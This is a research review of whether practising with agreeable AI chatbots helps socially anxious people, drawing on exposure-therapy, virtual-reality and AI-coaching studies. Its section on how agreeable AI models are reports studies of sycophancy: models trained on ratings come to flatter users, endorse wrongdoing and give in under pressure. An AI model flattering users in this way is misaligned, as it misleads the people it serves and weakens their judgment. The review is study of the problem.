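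Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from this literature. In 2016 Meulders and colleagues published two meta-analyses, one of studies that added safety behaviors to exposure and one of studies that removed them. Adding them had no significant effect, while removing them had a marginally significant benefit. Results varied a lot between studies, and the reviewers called the evidence inconclusive.

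Lancaster (2017), in *A Multi-method Investigation of the Acquisition and Treatment of Pathological Fear*, argued that this analysis may have hidden a real effect. Some of the studies measured fear while one group still had its safety aids, which could make the aids look helpful. Others gave the same people both treatments, as Wells and colleagues had done. In a new meta-analysis that excluded these crossover studies and accounted for whether the groups took the final test under the same conditions, Lancaster found that removing safety behaviors improved results, while adding them made results worse only under some conditions, such as when treating specific phobias.

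This last finding is odd because Blakey and Abramowitz had guessed the opposite. They noticed that most of the studies in which safety behaviors did no harm concerned specific fears, and suggested that these behaviors might be less of a problem for a fear of spiders than for social anxiety. They concluded overall that safety behaviors tend to interfere with exposure, but not always, and that therapists should remove them as soon as patients are willing.

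They also complained that most experiments either allowed safety behaviors throughout or banned them, which is a poor test of using them judiciously. Three years later they helped run a better test. In *A randomized controlled trial of the judicious use of safety behaviors*, Blakey, Abramowitz and colleagues (2019) assigned 60 adults with a serious fear of spiders to four sessions of exposure, either with judicious use of safety behaviors or with none. Both groups improved greatly and kept their gains a month later. They didn't differ significantly in results or in how tolerable they found the treatment, so the trial didn't support critics' prediction that safety behaviors do harm or supporters' claim that they make exposure more acceptable. With about 30 people in each group, however, it could have missed a modest difference.

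I think the evidence supports a fairly weak version of each side's claim. Safety behaviors probably slow learning in social anxiety, but someone who uses one briefly on the way to a real encounter probably loses little. The trials of judicious use support a gentle AI only when it is used in that brief, preparatory way. Rachman and colleagues never recommended rehearsing with an agreeable partner every evening with no plan to stop.

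### Preventing the outcome or helping a person approach

Much of the disagreement makes more sense if we ask how a precaution affects the feared outcome. In an experiment by Telch and Plasencia, some spider-fearful students faced a spider trapped under a transparent box. They did no better than people who had no exposure, and they were more afraid afterwards than students who faced the spider without the box.

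Gloves, by contrast, still allow some patients to learn. Blakey and Abramowitz imagine a woman who fears that a spider will jump on her head and lay eggs in her hair. If she wears gloves only because the spider's texture disgusts her, they help her approach it without preventing what she fears, so she can still learn that it doesn't happen. For a patient who fears being bitten on the hand, the same gloves would prevent the feared outcome.

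If a user fears rejection, practicing with an agreeable AI keeps the feared outcome from happening, like putting a box over a spider. If she fears that she can't get a coherent sentence out, the practice is closer to touching the spider with a glove on, because she could still fail at that with a chatbot. Other uses of the AI also differ in whether the feared outcome can still happen.

| Use of the AI | Can a person still react badly? | Effect on exposure |
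|---|---|---|
| Agreeable practice partner in place of exposure | No | Prevents the feared outcome |
| Agreeable practice partner before a real encounter | Yes, in the encounter | Supports approach if the user goes through with it |
| Coach that drafts a message or script | Yes | Supports approach, but the user may credit the script |
| Reassurance before an encounter | Yes | Supports approach if the user asks once and then goes |
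| Reassurance after an encounter | The person has already reacted | Comes too late to prevent the outcome, but may distort what the user learns |
| Companion in place of people | No | Replaces approach with avoidance |

An experiment on claustrophobia suggests why relying on a script is risky. In 2008 Powers and colleagues gave people a vitamin C tablet before they went into a small chamber. They told one group that it was a sedative that would make the exposure easier, another that it was a stimulant that would make it harder, and a third that it was a placebo. A week later, only the group told it was a sedative had become more afraid again. They had come away less confident that they could cope. A user who thinks her supervisor was kind because ChatGPT wrote the email could come away with the same doubt. If so, an AI coach would do less harm by telling her truthfully that the wording made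 little difference.

The effect of reassurance after the event is less clear. Clinicians distinguish preventive safety behaviors, such as touching a dirty surface through a tissue, from restorative ones, such as washing one's hands afterwards. A 2016 systematic review that Lancaster cites concluded that preventive behaviors do more harm, presumably because a person who cleans up later has at least touched the surface. But Lancaster notes that nearly all the research on restorative behaviors concerns problems such as OCD and health anxiety. Social encounters are also more open to interpretation, so if the woman asks a chatbot on Thursday evening what her colleague's silence meant, its answer could change her memory of what happened, for better or worse.

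In a study of 58 people with claustrophobic fear, exposure worked less well when safety aids, such as a window they could open, were available, whether or not people used them. A friend or therapist would rarely be with the woman in the purchasing meeting, but a chatbot could be on the phone in her pocket. If she leaves the phone at her desk, she has to find out how she manages without the chatbot.

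## Does practice with artificial partners carry over to people?

The woman on the purchasing team was calm by her tenth rehearsal, but she rehearsed in a chat window and her meeting will be in a room full of people. Whether she will stay calm there is a question of transfer, which is how well what people learn in practice carries over to real encounters. Exposure therapists faced the same question before chatbots existed, because patients who lose a fear in the clinic often feel it again somewhere else.

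### Why fear returns in a new place

This return of fear is the renewal mentioned earlier, and much of what researchers know about it comes from the psychologist Mark Bouton's experiments. Paskewitz and colleagues describe the simplest design. Rats learn in one chamber that a signal predicts a shock. The experimenters then present the signal without the shock, keeping half of the rats in the same chamber and moving the other half to a second one, which may differ in its smell, its walls or the spacing of the bars on the floor. Finally, all the rats encounter the signal in the first chamber. Only the rats that had switched chambers become afraid again.

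Fear can also return in a third chamber that the animal has never associated with danger or safety. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* explains that the signal now has two meanings, and the surroundings indicate which one applies. In a new place that gives no hint, the animal tends to treat the signal as dangerous. Fear therefore spreads easily to new places, but learning that the signal is safe mostly doesn't. Renewal also occurs in people, and *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* notes that researchers use it as a model of relapse after exposure therapy.

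The woman may have learned to dread objecting years ago, perhaps at school. She rehearsed at her kitchen table, and the test is in a meeting room. These three settings correspond to the chambers in the three-chamber design, but they differ by much more than their floors.

Renewal doesn't always appear. In *Enhanced Discriminative Fear Learning of Phobia-Irrelevant Stimuli in Spider-Fearful Individuals*, the experimenters used virtual rooms as the different places, and fear did not return when the room changed. They suspect that they ran the phases too close together, since earlier human studies had usually waited 24 hours before the final test. The woman's meeting is the day after her rehearsal, so her gap is close to the one in those earlier studies.

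The learning rule used earlier shows why practicing in several places should help. The earlier calculations left out the room, which is also a cue. Suppose she repeatedly objects to real colleagues in one room and nobody snaps. Objecting starts with a fear value of 0.8 and the room with a value of zero. If she learns about both at the same rate, the rule lowers the two values equally until they add up to zero, with objecting at 0.4 and the room at −0.4. She now feels calm when she objects in that room, but in a new one she would feel a fear of 0.4.

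Further practice in the first room would change nothing. If she practices in a second room until she is calm there, the remaining 0.4 splits in the same way, and her fear falls to 0.2. A third room lowers it to 0.1. On these assumptions, every new setting halves the fear she takes to the next one.

Experiments on spider phobia had similar results. According to *In Vivo versus Augmented Reality Exposure*, fear returned less in people who had practiced in several virtual settings and with several virtual spiders than in people who had seen the same spider in the same place. A chatbot can easily play a new colleague every evening, which is like changing the spider. But the user would still meet each one as text on the same screen, so the setting would hardly vary.

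### Three trials of virtual people

Researchers have compared artificial partners with real ones most carefully in virtual reality. Three randomized trials assigned people with social anxiety disorder to virtual exposure, real exposure, or a waiting list. A therapist controlled how the virtual people reacted and could make them seem bored or unfriendly. None of the trials used a modern language model.

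*Virtual reality exposure therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Anderson, Price and colleagues, 2013) studied 97 adults whose main fear was public speaking. Some gave speeches to virtual audiences and others to a therapy group. *Exposure to virtual social interactions in the treatment of social anxiety disorder* (Kampmann, Emmelkamp and colleagues, 2016), the trial with the virtual blind date mentioned earlier, included 60 adults with a wider range of social fears. Those in real-life exposure practiced in places such as supermarkets, cafés and subway stations. *Virtual reality compared with in vivo exposure* (Bouchard, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2018) studied 59 patients who also had varied fears. Two of its virtual scenarios featured unfriendly neighbors and a salesperson who wouldn't take no for an answer.

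| | Anderson and colleagues | Bouchard and colleagues | Kampmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 8 sessions | 14 sessions, mostly cognitive therapy at first, then exposure | 10 sessions, exposure only |
| Test of behavior | Speech before and after treatment | Filmed speech before and after treatment | Speech to a two-person jury before and after treatment |
| Last follow-up | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
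| Virtual compared with real exposure | No difference | Virtual better on the main questionnaire | Real better on most measures of social anxiety |

In Kampmann's trial, real and virtual exposure both reduced social anxiety more than waiting did, but real exposure reduced it much more. Average scores on the Liebowitz scale fell from 69 to 39 with real exposure and from 73 to 56 with virtual exposure. Three months later, the real exposure group had improved further, to 30, while the virtual group was at 58. At the end of treatment, nearly half of the virtual group had improved by a reliable amount, as had half of the people on the waiting list.

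Real and virtual exposure differed most clearly in their effect on fear of negative evaluation, or worry about what others think of you. Real exposure lowered it substantially, while virtual exposure lowered it no more than waiting did. Kampmann and colleagues suggest two reasons. A patient can tell herself that the virtual world is "not real so I do not need to be afraid", and the virtual people had no facial expressions, so they couldn't show disapproval. But the virtual audience in Anderson's trial did have expressions, and fear of negative evaluation was still the one measure on which the virtual group did no better than the waiting list.

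Someone who rehearses with a chatbot may likewise get better at saying the words and feel less tense, but still worry just as much about what her colleagues think.

In Bouchard's study, however, fear of negative evaluation fell about equally with virtual and real exposure. These patients had first spent six sessions on a version of Clark and Wells's therapy, examining their beliefs about how others judged them. This may have prepared them to learn from a virtual neighbor's criticism. Bouchard and colleagues also point out that their therapists stayed with the patients, whereas Kampmann's therapists sat behind a one-way mirror and spoke over an intercom. Patients who had a better relationship with their therapist improved more. Someone who rehearses alone with a chatbot does so without this preparation or a therapist.

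The advantage for virtual exposure in Bouchard's trial is less impressive than it sounds. The virtual group's Liebowitz score fell from 85 to 52 and the real group's from 75 to 56, so the virtual group improved more partly because it started higher. Real exposure may also have been at a disadvantage, because patients spent at most four hours on it, compared with about seven in Kampmann's trial, and some exercises required a trip outside the office. Two of the researchers own shares in a company that makes virtual environments, although it didn't make the ones used in the trial.

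Kampmann's comparison is also confounded, because people in real exposure could practice in more, and more varied, situations, including ones from their own lives. Variety alone could explain some of their advantage, in which case a virtual program with many more scenarios might close the gap.

### What the trials tested with real people

Giving a speech to a live audience directly tests whether practice with a virtual audience carries over to people. Kampmann's participants had two minutes to prepare and then spoke to a jury for up to five minutes on a subject such as nuclear power. After treatment, those who had practiced with virtual people spoke for an average of 28 seconds longer, and those who had practiced in real situations spoke for 48 seconds longer. Both groups did better than the waiting list, and the difference between the two treatment groups could easily be due to chance. Judges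 who didn't know which treatment a speaker had received rated only the speeches of the group that practiced in real situations as better than the waiting list's.

Anderson's participants also seem to have spoken to real people. Georgia State University's *Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for the Treatment of Social Phobia* (2015), a registration entry that appears to describe the same trial, specifies an audience of two to four trained students. Relative to the waiting list, the virtual group spoke for longer after treatment, but the group that had practiced with real listeners did not. Bouchard's patients spoke for as long as they could, up to six minutes, while a camera recorded them, and the published description doesn't mention a live audience. Independent raters found about the same improvement after virtual and real exposure.

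These results are encouraging because people who practiced with virtual listeners could do more in front of real ones. But all three trials tested people only on a speech, even though Kampmann's virtual people had been designed for conversation and most of what a socially anxious person dreads involves someone answering back. None of the trials repeated the speech at follow-up, so the evidence that the benefits lasted comes from questionnaires and, in Anderson's trial, diagnostic interviews after three months. *The Simulation Game* notes that the interviewers didn't know which treatment each person had received.

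Reviewers tend to conclude that virtual and real exposure work about equally well. Ghorayeb, Kalahasthi and Hosseini-Kamkar (2026), in *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*, reviewed 41 trials and found virtual exposure generally as effective as real exposure for social anxiety. However, they wrongly list Kampmann's trial as showing no difference. In *Inferiority or Even Superiority of Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy in Phobias?*, results from small trials on social phobia vary widely, from about one standard deviation in favor of real exposure to about half a standard deviation in favor of virtual exposure.

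A more recent Danish trial somewhat strengthens the case for virtual practice. In *Virtual reality-based exposure with 360° video as part of cognitive behavioral therapy*, Ørskov, Runge and colleagues used filmed actors instead of animated characters. In a canteen scene, the software chose at random whether the patient's colleagues would be friendly, neutral or hostile, so a patient who expected hostility could turn out to be wrong. Virtual and real exposure reduced social anxiety by similar amounts, and 16% of patients dropped out of the virtual treatment, compared with 38% for real exposure. However, the trial had only 51 participants across three groups, so it could have missed a sizable difference, and its main measure was a questionnaire.

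Some virtual reality studies report that people continue to improve after they stop using the headset. Lindner, Dafgård and colleagues (2021), in *Is Continued Improvement After Automated Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for Spider Phobia*, discuss the "lowered threshold" hypothesis, which holds that virtual practice makes people more ready to face what they fear in real life, and that doing so leads to further improvement. The argument for a gentle AI partner is similar. In Kampmann's trial, the group that kept improving was the one given real exposure, but the therapists had been told not to encourage practice outside the sessions. In a fair test, therapists would encourage this practice and record how often people did it.

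### An AI coach for public speaking

Newer systems replace the therapist at the controls with a language model. In *Designing and evaluating LLM-driven coaching agents for VR public speaking practice* (Chang, Che and Zhang, 2026), 120 people with at least some fear of public speaking each gave two speeches to nine listeners and three judges in a virtual classroom. The judges gave feedback between the speeches. For half of the participants, a language model wrote the feedback from a transcript of the speech and a record of where the speaker had looked. The other half heard a recorded script of about the same length, with general advice such as speaking at a steady pace.

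The participants returned after a week and after a month to speak in the same classroom without coaching. They rated their anxiety from 0 to 100 each time.

| Average anxiety just after speaking | Personal AI coaching | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| First speech | 60 | 61 |
| Second speech, after feedback | 42 | 55 |
| One week later | 44 | 57 |
| One month later | 46 | 58 |

A single round of personal coaching was followed by a difference of about 12 points that remained a month later. This is good evidence that what a coach tells people matters. But it provides little evidence about transfer, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, because every speech took place in the same room with the same audience. If people associate safety with the place where they learn it, we would expect lower anxiety in that classroom even if participants had become no braver elsewhere. The study also had no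 independent ratings of the speeches.

The designers made the audience agreeable. It nodded and sometimes applauded, and it never frowned or became more hostile when someone spoke badly. The people who received general advice gave four speeches to this audience over a month, and their anxiety after speaking fell by only three points from the first speech to the last. The study had no group that didn't practice, and four speeches aren't many, but the agreeable audience evidently did little by itself to reduce their anxiety.

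In an earlier system, by contrast, the audience could lose interest in the speaker. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Therapy With Personalized Real-Time Arousal Detection and Feedback*, had 50 young adults practice speeches while a headband measured their brain waves and pulse. When a speaker became too tense, more of the virtual listeners looked bored, fell asleep or checked their phones. After four weekly sessions, fear of public speaking had fallen considerably compared with a waiting list. Scores on the Liebowitz scale, which covers many kinds of social situations, had barely changed by comparison (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations). The improvement seems to have been mostly limited to what people had practiced. The design also has a flaw for socially anxious users, since it taught them that listeners lose interest when a speaker feels nervous, which many of them already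 believe.

### Conversation practice and later contact with people

Researchers have done even less follow-up on conversation practice with language models. The best evidence is still the Rehearsal study, which ended with a conflict with a real person. The Trucey study had no such test.

*Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for children. The child joins a group chat in which a boy called Sagi refuses to invite his friend Reut to a "boys only" birthday party. At each turn, the software decides how firmly Sagi resists compromise. A mentor character steps in with a red, yellow or green light to prompt the child to stop, think about the others' point of view or carry on. Twenty-eight children aged 9 to 11 took part, and afterwards they felt more able to cope with unpleasant messages. They liked knowing that nobody would hold what they wrote against them. However,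 the study had no comparison group and did not measure how the children behaved in their own group chats.

No trial of AI conversation practice appears to have counted how often anxious users later talked to people, though this wouldn't be hard to do. *The Use of Virtual Reality Interventions to Promote Positive Mental Health* describes a pilot study in which 15 patients with social anxiety disorder had up to 16 sessions of virtual reality therapy, and researchers tracked their social activity with diaries. The study had no control group, so the diaries couldn't show what the therapy had caused. But a randomized trial of chatbot practice that used diaries would better test whether the practice carries over to people than another anxiety questionnaire would.

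### People who lack a skill and people who can't use it

Practice can fail to carry over to people because the user practiced something she could already do. Some socially anxious people have never learned how to join a conversation or turn down a request, often because they have avoided such situations since childhood. Others know how but can't do it when they are afraid. Both groups fall silent, so they look alike to an observer.

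Kampmann's trial suggests that fear accounts for part of the problem. The treatment was only exposure, with no lessons in how to give a speech. Yet judges thought the people who had done real-life exposure gave better speeches afterwards. These people may have picked up some skill during treatment, but a simpler explanation is that being less afraid let them use skills they already had.

A chatbot can help tell the two apart. If the woman writes a clear, polite objection on her first attempt on Wednesday but can't say it on Thursday, she doesn't need better wording. If she still can't work out what to say after several attempts in private, some coaching would be worthwhile.

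In 2014 the psychologist Deborah Beidel and colleagues reported a trial in which 106 adults with social anxiety disorder received exposure alone, received exposure combined with social skills training, or stayed on a waiting list. After 12 weeks, 67% of those in the combined treatment no longer had the disorder, compared with 54% of those who received exposure alone. That difference could be due to chance, but the combined treatment did produce better social skills. Adding skills training therefore seems to improve how people behave around others more reliably than it further reduces their fear.

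Beidel's program for children with social anxiety disorder does more than most to help skills carry over to everyday life. In a group, the children learn and practice skills such as starting a conversation or joining in a game. They also go on regular outings, such as bowling or eating pizza, with outgoing children who don't have an anxiety disorder, so that they use their new skills with unfamiliar peers outside the clinic. In a trial published in 2000 with 67 children aged 8 to 12, two-thirds of those in the program no longer had the disorder at the end, compared with 5% of those taught how to cope with tests.

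The trial can't show how much the outings contributed, because the children also had individual exposure sessions. The outings were gentle practice, as talking to an agreeable chatbot is, because the other children were there to be friendly. But unlike a chatbot, those children could get bored or prefer someone else's company, so an anxious child who had a good time with them learned something about other children.

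### Practice for job interviews

Job interviews are one of the few situations in which researchers have followed people from a simulated conversation to an employer's decision. The psychologist Matthew Smith and colleagues have tested a program in which users speak aloud to a filmed interviewer called Molly Porter and get feedback on each answer. Porter is friendly at the easiest level and noticeably less so at the hardest.

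In one early trial, 16 young autistic adults practiced with the program for about ten hours, while ten others did not. Those who practiced improved more in mock interviews with actors. Six months later, the researchers reached 23 of the 26, and those who had practiced were more likely to have found a competitive job or volunteer position. In a later trial with 71 autistic students in schools, those who practiced were less anxious about interviews and more likely to be employed within six months.

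A job offer is much better evidence of transfer than a lower anxiety rating. But the first trial was very small, and interviews are unusually well suited to rehearsal because they follow a predictable pattern and many candidates need to learn what to say. The participants also weren't selected for social anxiety, so someone who knows what to say but freezes in front of an interviewer might gain less.

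### What a text chatbot lacks

No study has varied all the features of practice and measured which best predict transfer to people. But the evidence above gives some idea of which features probably help, and how much of each a person gets by typing to an ordinary chatbot.

| Feature of practice | Reason to think it helps transfer | Ordinary text chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Several settings | Fear returned less after varied practice in the spider studies | Lacks it, unless the user changes where she practices |
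| Several partners | The same spider studies varied the spider | Can supply it |
| Voices, faces and onlookers | Practice shares more cues with the real encounter | Lacks them |
| Skills the user doesn't yet have | Interview training and Beidel's combined treatment | Can teach wording, but not speaking under pressure |
| An uncertain reaction | Leaves room for the user's prediction to be wrong | Possible, but not when the partner nearly always agrees |
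| Contact with real people during the program | Real exposure in Kampmann's trial and the children's outings | Lacks it, unless someone arranges it |

The evidence that faces matter is weaker than it may appear, because Anderson's virtual audience had faces but didn't reduce fear of negative evaluation more than waiting did. Practice with real people probably matters most, although the patients in Bouchard's virtual group improved without it. A language model has one clear advantage over the virtual people in these trials, because it can answer whatever the user says. Kampmann's therapists had to choose from partly scripted replies, and the researchers thought that freer, less predictable dialogue would have made the practice more effective.

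How closely a text chatbot can match the feared conversation also depends on where that conversation will take place. Lilo's chat window looks like WhatsApp because the children's real quarrels happen on WhatsApp. Someone afraid of declining an invitation by text can practice in nearly the conditions she will face, except that her friend isn't at the other end. The woman on the purchasing team has to speak to several people who are looking at her. She would come closer to those conditions by saying her objection aloud in the empty meeting room, and closer still by first disagreeing with one colleague over something less important.

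## How agreeable are AI models, in advice and in role-play?

The worry about rehearsing with a chatbot depends on AI models being more agreeable than people. If the woman's chatbot had been as likely to snap at her as her colleague is, her rehearsal on Wednesday evening would have been a fair test. Researchers have mostly measured agreeableness in advice, but a practice partner has to play somebody else. A model that tells users plainly when they are wrong might still give in after two sentences when it plays a forbidding colleague.

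### How training on ratings produces sycophancy

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it to be useful, and have relied heavily on human judgments to do so. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If raters like being agreed with, the reward model scores agreement higher, and the chatbot agrees more.

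Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can make a chatbot much more flattering. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the user, and raters pick the flattering one 55% of the time. The standard training method sets the gap between the two answers' scores to the logarithm of those odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If training runs its full course, it multiplies the chatbot's odds of flattering by e^(0.2/β), where a higher β keeps the chatbot closer to its earlier behavior. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 times as high, so a chatbot that flattered half the time before training would do so 88% of the time after it.

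Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, credits Sharma and colleagues (2023) with showing that assistants trained on human feedback lean toward the user's stated view. Human ratings are probably not the only cause. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, cite evidence that models can also become sycophantic by imitating example answers, even when the examples are carefully filtered and no rater compares answers. They add that nobody has yet established a fix at the training stage.

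### Advice about real conflicts

The best comparison of AI models with people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in March. They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image too readily. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with them but still flatters them. Socially anxious people tend to be hard on themselves, so a sycophantic coach may seem to them like a friend who is kind enough to disagree.

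The researchers tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and counted how often each endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They left out answers that took no clear side.

| Material | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more often than people |
| Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
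| Descriptions of harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | No human figure | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues' headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The article doesn't make clear whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. For the advice requests, a relative difference would mean the models endorsed about 58% of actions, and a percentage-point difference would mean about 87%. A chart that labels each model with its difference from the human 39% suggests percentage points. The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose posts whose writers the community had condemned.

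They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, 1,605 people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The sycophantic version of the model endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

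| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the critical one (7-point scales) | Imagined disputes | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, the more realistic case, but half a point is still a lot for a single conversation. In messages to the other person in the dispute, three-quarters of people who had received the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received the flattering one. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

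The study by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much the flattery made people surer of themselves and how much the criticism made them less sure. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Socially anxious users might well take such replies as disapproval, since they tend to read uncertain signals negatively.

People preferred the AI that misled them, rating its answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". The replies swayed people just as much whether the tone was warmer or more neutral, and telling people that a human had written the reply made no difference either.

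This gives developers a reason to keep the flattery. When a company compares two versions of its chatbot, it usually looks at how users rate the answers and whether they return, and the flattering version is likely to do better on both. Training the next model on those ratings then increases the flattery. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct this and suggest that regulators require audits before release. However, developers also face some pressure to reduce flattery. Parikh notes that a developer has withdrawn at least one widely used update for being too agreeable, and about a third of Americans who use AI for social purposes say it sometimes agrees with them too much.

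The study covered advice on conflicts people had already had and included no rehearsal, so it is evidence about AI as a coach. If the woman asks a chatbot whether she is right about the supplier, it will probably say yes, and she will go into Thursday's meeting more sure of her case and less curious about her colleague's. The extra conviction might even help someone who usually says nothing, but it won't prepare her for a good counterargument.

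### Has sycophancy fallen?

Cheng and colleagues tested models that are now old. Between June and September 2026, Parikh sent the same scripted messages to 60 models from 13 companies. In each script, a user presses four times for something the model shouldn't give. One user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, another wants a doctor's note for a sick day he didn't take, and a third wants to hear that quitting work to day-trade is a good idea.

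Newer and more capable models gave in less often. Capability and the rate of giving in had a correlation between −0.64 and −0.69, and the pattern also held within companies, so it doesn't just reflect which companies make the best models. By contrast, earlier research found that sycophancy grew as models got larger. In a second set of six scripts, Anthropic's models gave in 7% of the time, OpenAI's 38% and Meta's 58%, but most of the difference between companies came from one message in one script. The scoring is also strict, since a model that warns a student against leaving nursing school and then apologizes for the warning counts as having given in. This second test included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on the day of the test.

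Pulipaka and colleagues, also in September, reported less encouraging results. They had an AI play a user who adapts to the model's answers over five messages, and scored agreement separately from sympathy. For example, someone whose friends have just humiliated him for believing the earth is flat needs to hear that it is round, but also deserves some warmth. The eight models tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, and became cold when told to put accuracy first. The scenarios were unusually hard, because the researchers wrote two versions of each and, where they could, kept one that another model had failed. Coldness could be a problem in a coach, because an anxious user who feels dismissed may not come back.

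Models therefore seem to have become better at resisting open pressure, but some sycophancy remains. It is less clear whether they have also stopped endorsing users who don't pressure them, the behavior Cheng and colleagues measured. There appear to be no published sycophancy scores yet for models released after September 2026.

### How chatbots treat vulnerable users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, the Nature Medicine audit mentioned earlier. In the audit, an AI model played users who each had one of five mental health vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or help with something risky. The model had instructions to draw each chatbot into a mistake within ten exchanges. Each chatbot went through all 30 combinations three times, and another model scored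 its behavior from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores varied widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.0 (lower is better), followed by GPT-5 at 3.0, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. The score also covers behavior other than sycophancy, including how a chatbot responds to talk of self-harm.

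Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew out the worst behavior from chatbots, and those with OCD drew out the least bad. Among the six aims, seeking reassurance produced the lowest scores for bad behavior. This fits poorly with the argument that reassurance is the main danger of chatbots for anxious people. However, that argument is about people who ask for reassurance dozens of times, and ten exchanges are too few to show what happens then. Users with OCD did draw out worse behavior when they tried to depend on the chatbot emotionally.

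The simulated users most like socially anxious people were those with insecure attachment, who feared abandonment and sought reassurance. Their scores were in the middle. Scores rose as conversations went on. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that intervening early reduced the problem for the next five exchanges.

### Staying in character

In role-play, a model's opinions matter less than whether it can keep playing a character whose manner differs from its own. A model playing a cold or hostile person may soften harsh remarks, concede at the first reasonable argument, or help the user when she gets stuck. VChatter's designers asked for gentleness, but some users found Trucey too agreeable even though its designers had asked for a mean supervisor.

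Experts made a similar complaint in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025). Twelve trained volunteers in Singapore each spent about half an hour supporting SimClient, a distressed person played by GPT-4o, and six mental health professionals then reviewed the recordings. One professional called the client "too perfect" and another "too helpful". They expected a real client to hesitate, resist suggestions and dwell on bad feelings. SimClient accepted the first suggestion in one session, and in another it asked the volunteer how they were doing.

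The volunteers gave a median realism rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 3.5 from the experts. One expert thought a volunteer had mistaken the client's agreement for real progress. A socially anxious user could make the same mistake with a practice partner, with no expert watching. But SimClient was playing someone who wanted help, so its readiness to accept help is weak evidence of how GPT-4o would play a hostile colleague.

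Later research on simulated therapy clients suggests the problem is common. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) reports that many of these clients become compliant after only a few turns. The obvious remedy is to tell the model to be difficult. For example, the prompt in *Conversation Coach* (2026), a tool for practicing annual reviews, instructs the model to play a defensive, withdrawn or distressed employee and never break character. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of making a simulated client difficult.

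| Method | Cooperative replies | Realism, rated by experts (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A personal profile only | 88% | 1.87 |
| Random emotions added at each turn | 79% | 1.95 |
| A profile that makes the client unreceptive | 62% | 2.01 |
| Extra training on conversations with resistant clients | 61% | 2.39 |

Making the client unreceptive reduced cooperative replies almost as much as extra training did. But the unreceptive client kept resisting in the same way, and experts found it less believable. Models also resisted at the wrong moments. When GPT-5.1 played clients from a set of counseling sessions, only 59% of its resistant replies came where the original client had resisted. The figure was 70% for the specially trained model, though it had the advantage of training on the same collection. An AI model had also written much of the resistance in the original sessions.

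In *PatientAct*, Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) argue that simulated therapy clients are too agreeable because of how designers describe them. A label such as "high resistance" applies equally to every subject, whereas a real client may talk freely about sleeping badly but refuse to discuss childhood. Their simulated client has a trust score that rises or falls with what the therapist says, and it doesn't reveal painful memories until the score is high enough. In their tests, it resisted more realistically than earlier simulators.

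*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models play 800 fictional characters, from heroes to villains. Average scores for staying in character fell from 3.21 for heroes to 2.62 for villains. The largest drop, from 3.14 to 2.71, was between flawed but decent characters and merely selfish ones. A forbidding colleague is probably closer to the selfish type than to a villain. The models also often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression, so a user who asks for a cutting colleague may get a cartoon bully, which is no better than an overly agreeable one for testing what her real colleague would do.

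Socially anxious people also fear that others will lose interest in them, and models seem to be poor at playing someone who has lost interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used real sales chats from a Chinese matchmaking service. A model read each chat up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who didn't buy, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Real customers said "not now" and stopped, while simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient made it more reluctant on average, but often when it was playing the wrong customers, including those who went on to buy.

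Other studies also found simulated customers to be polite. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39% of the simulated customers' messages contained a "please", a "thank you" or something similar, about twice the rate for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 15% of people's, so someone who dreads one-word answers would seldom have received one from GPT-4o.

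The newest models are less compliant in at least one role, that of a chatbot's user. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had five models write the user's next message. Four of the five pushed back more than real users did. After a challenge, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back 43% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 27%, compared with about 21% for real users.

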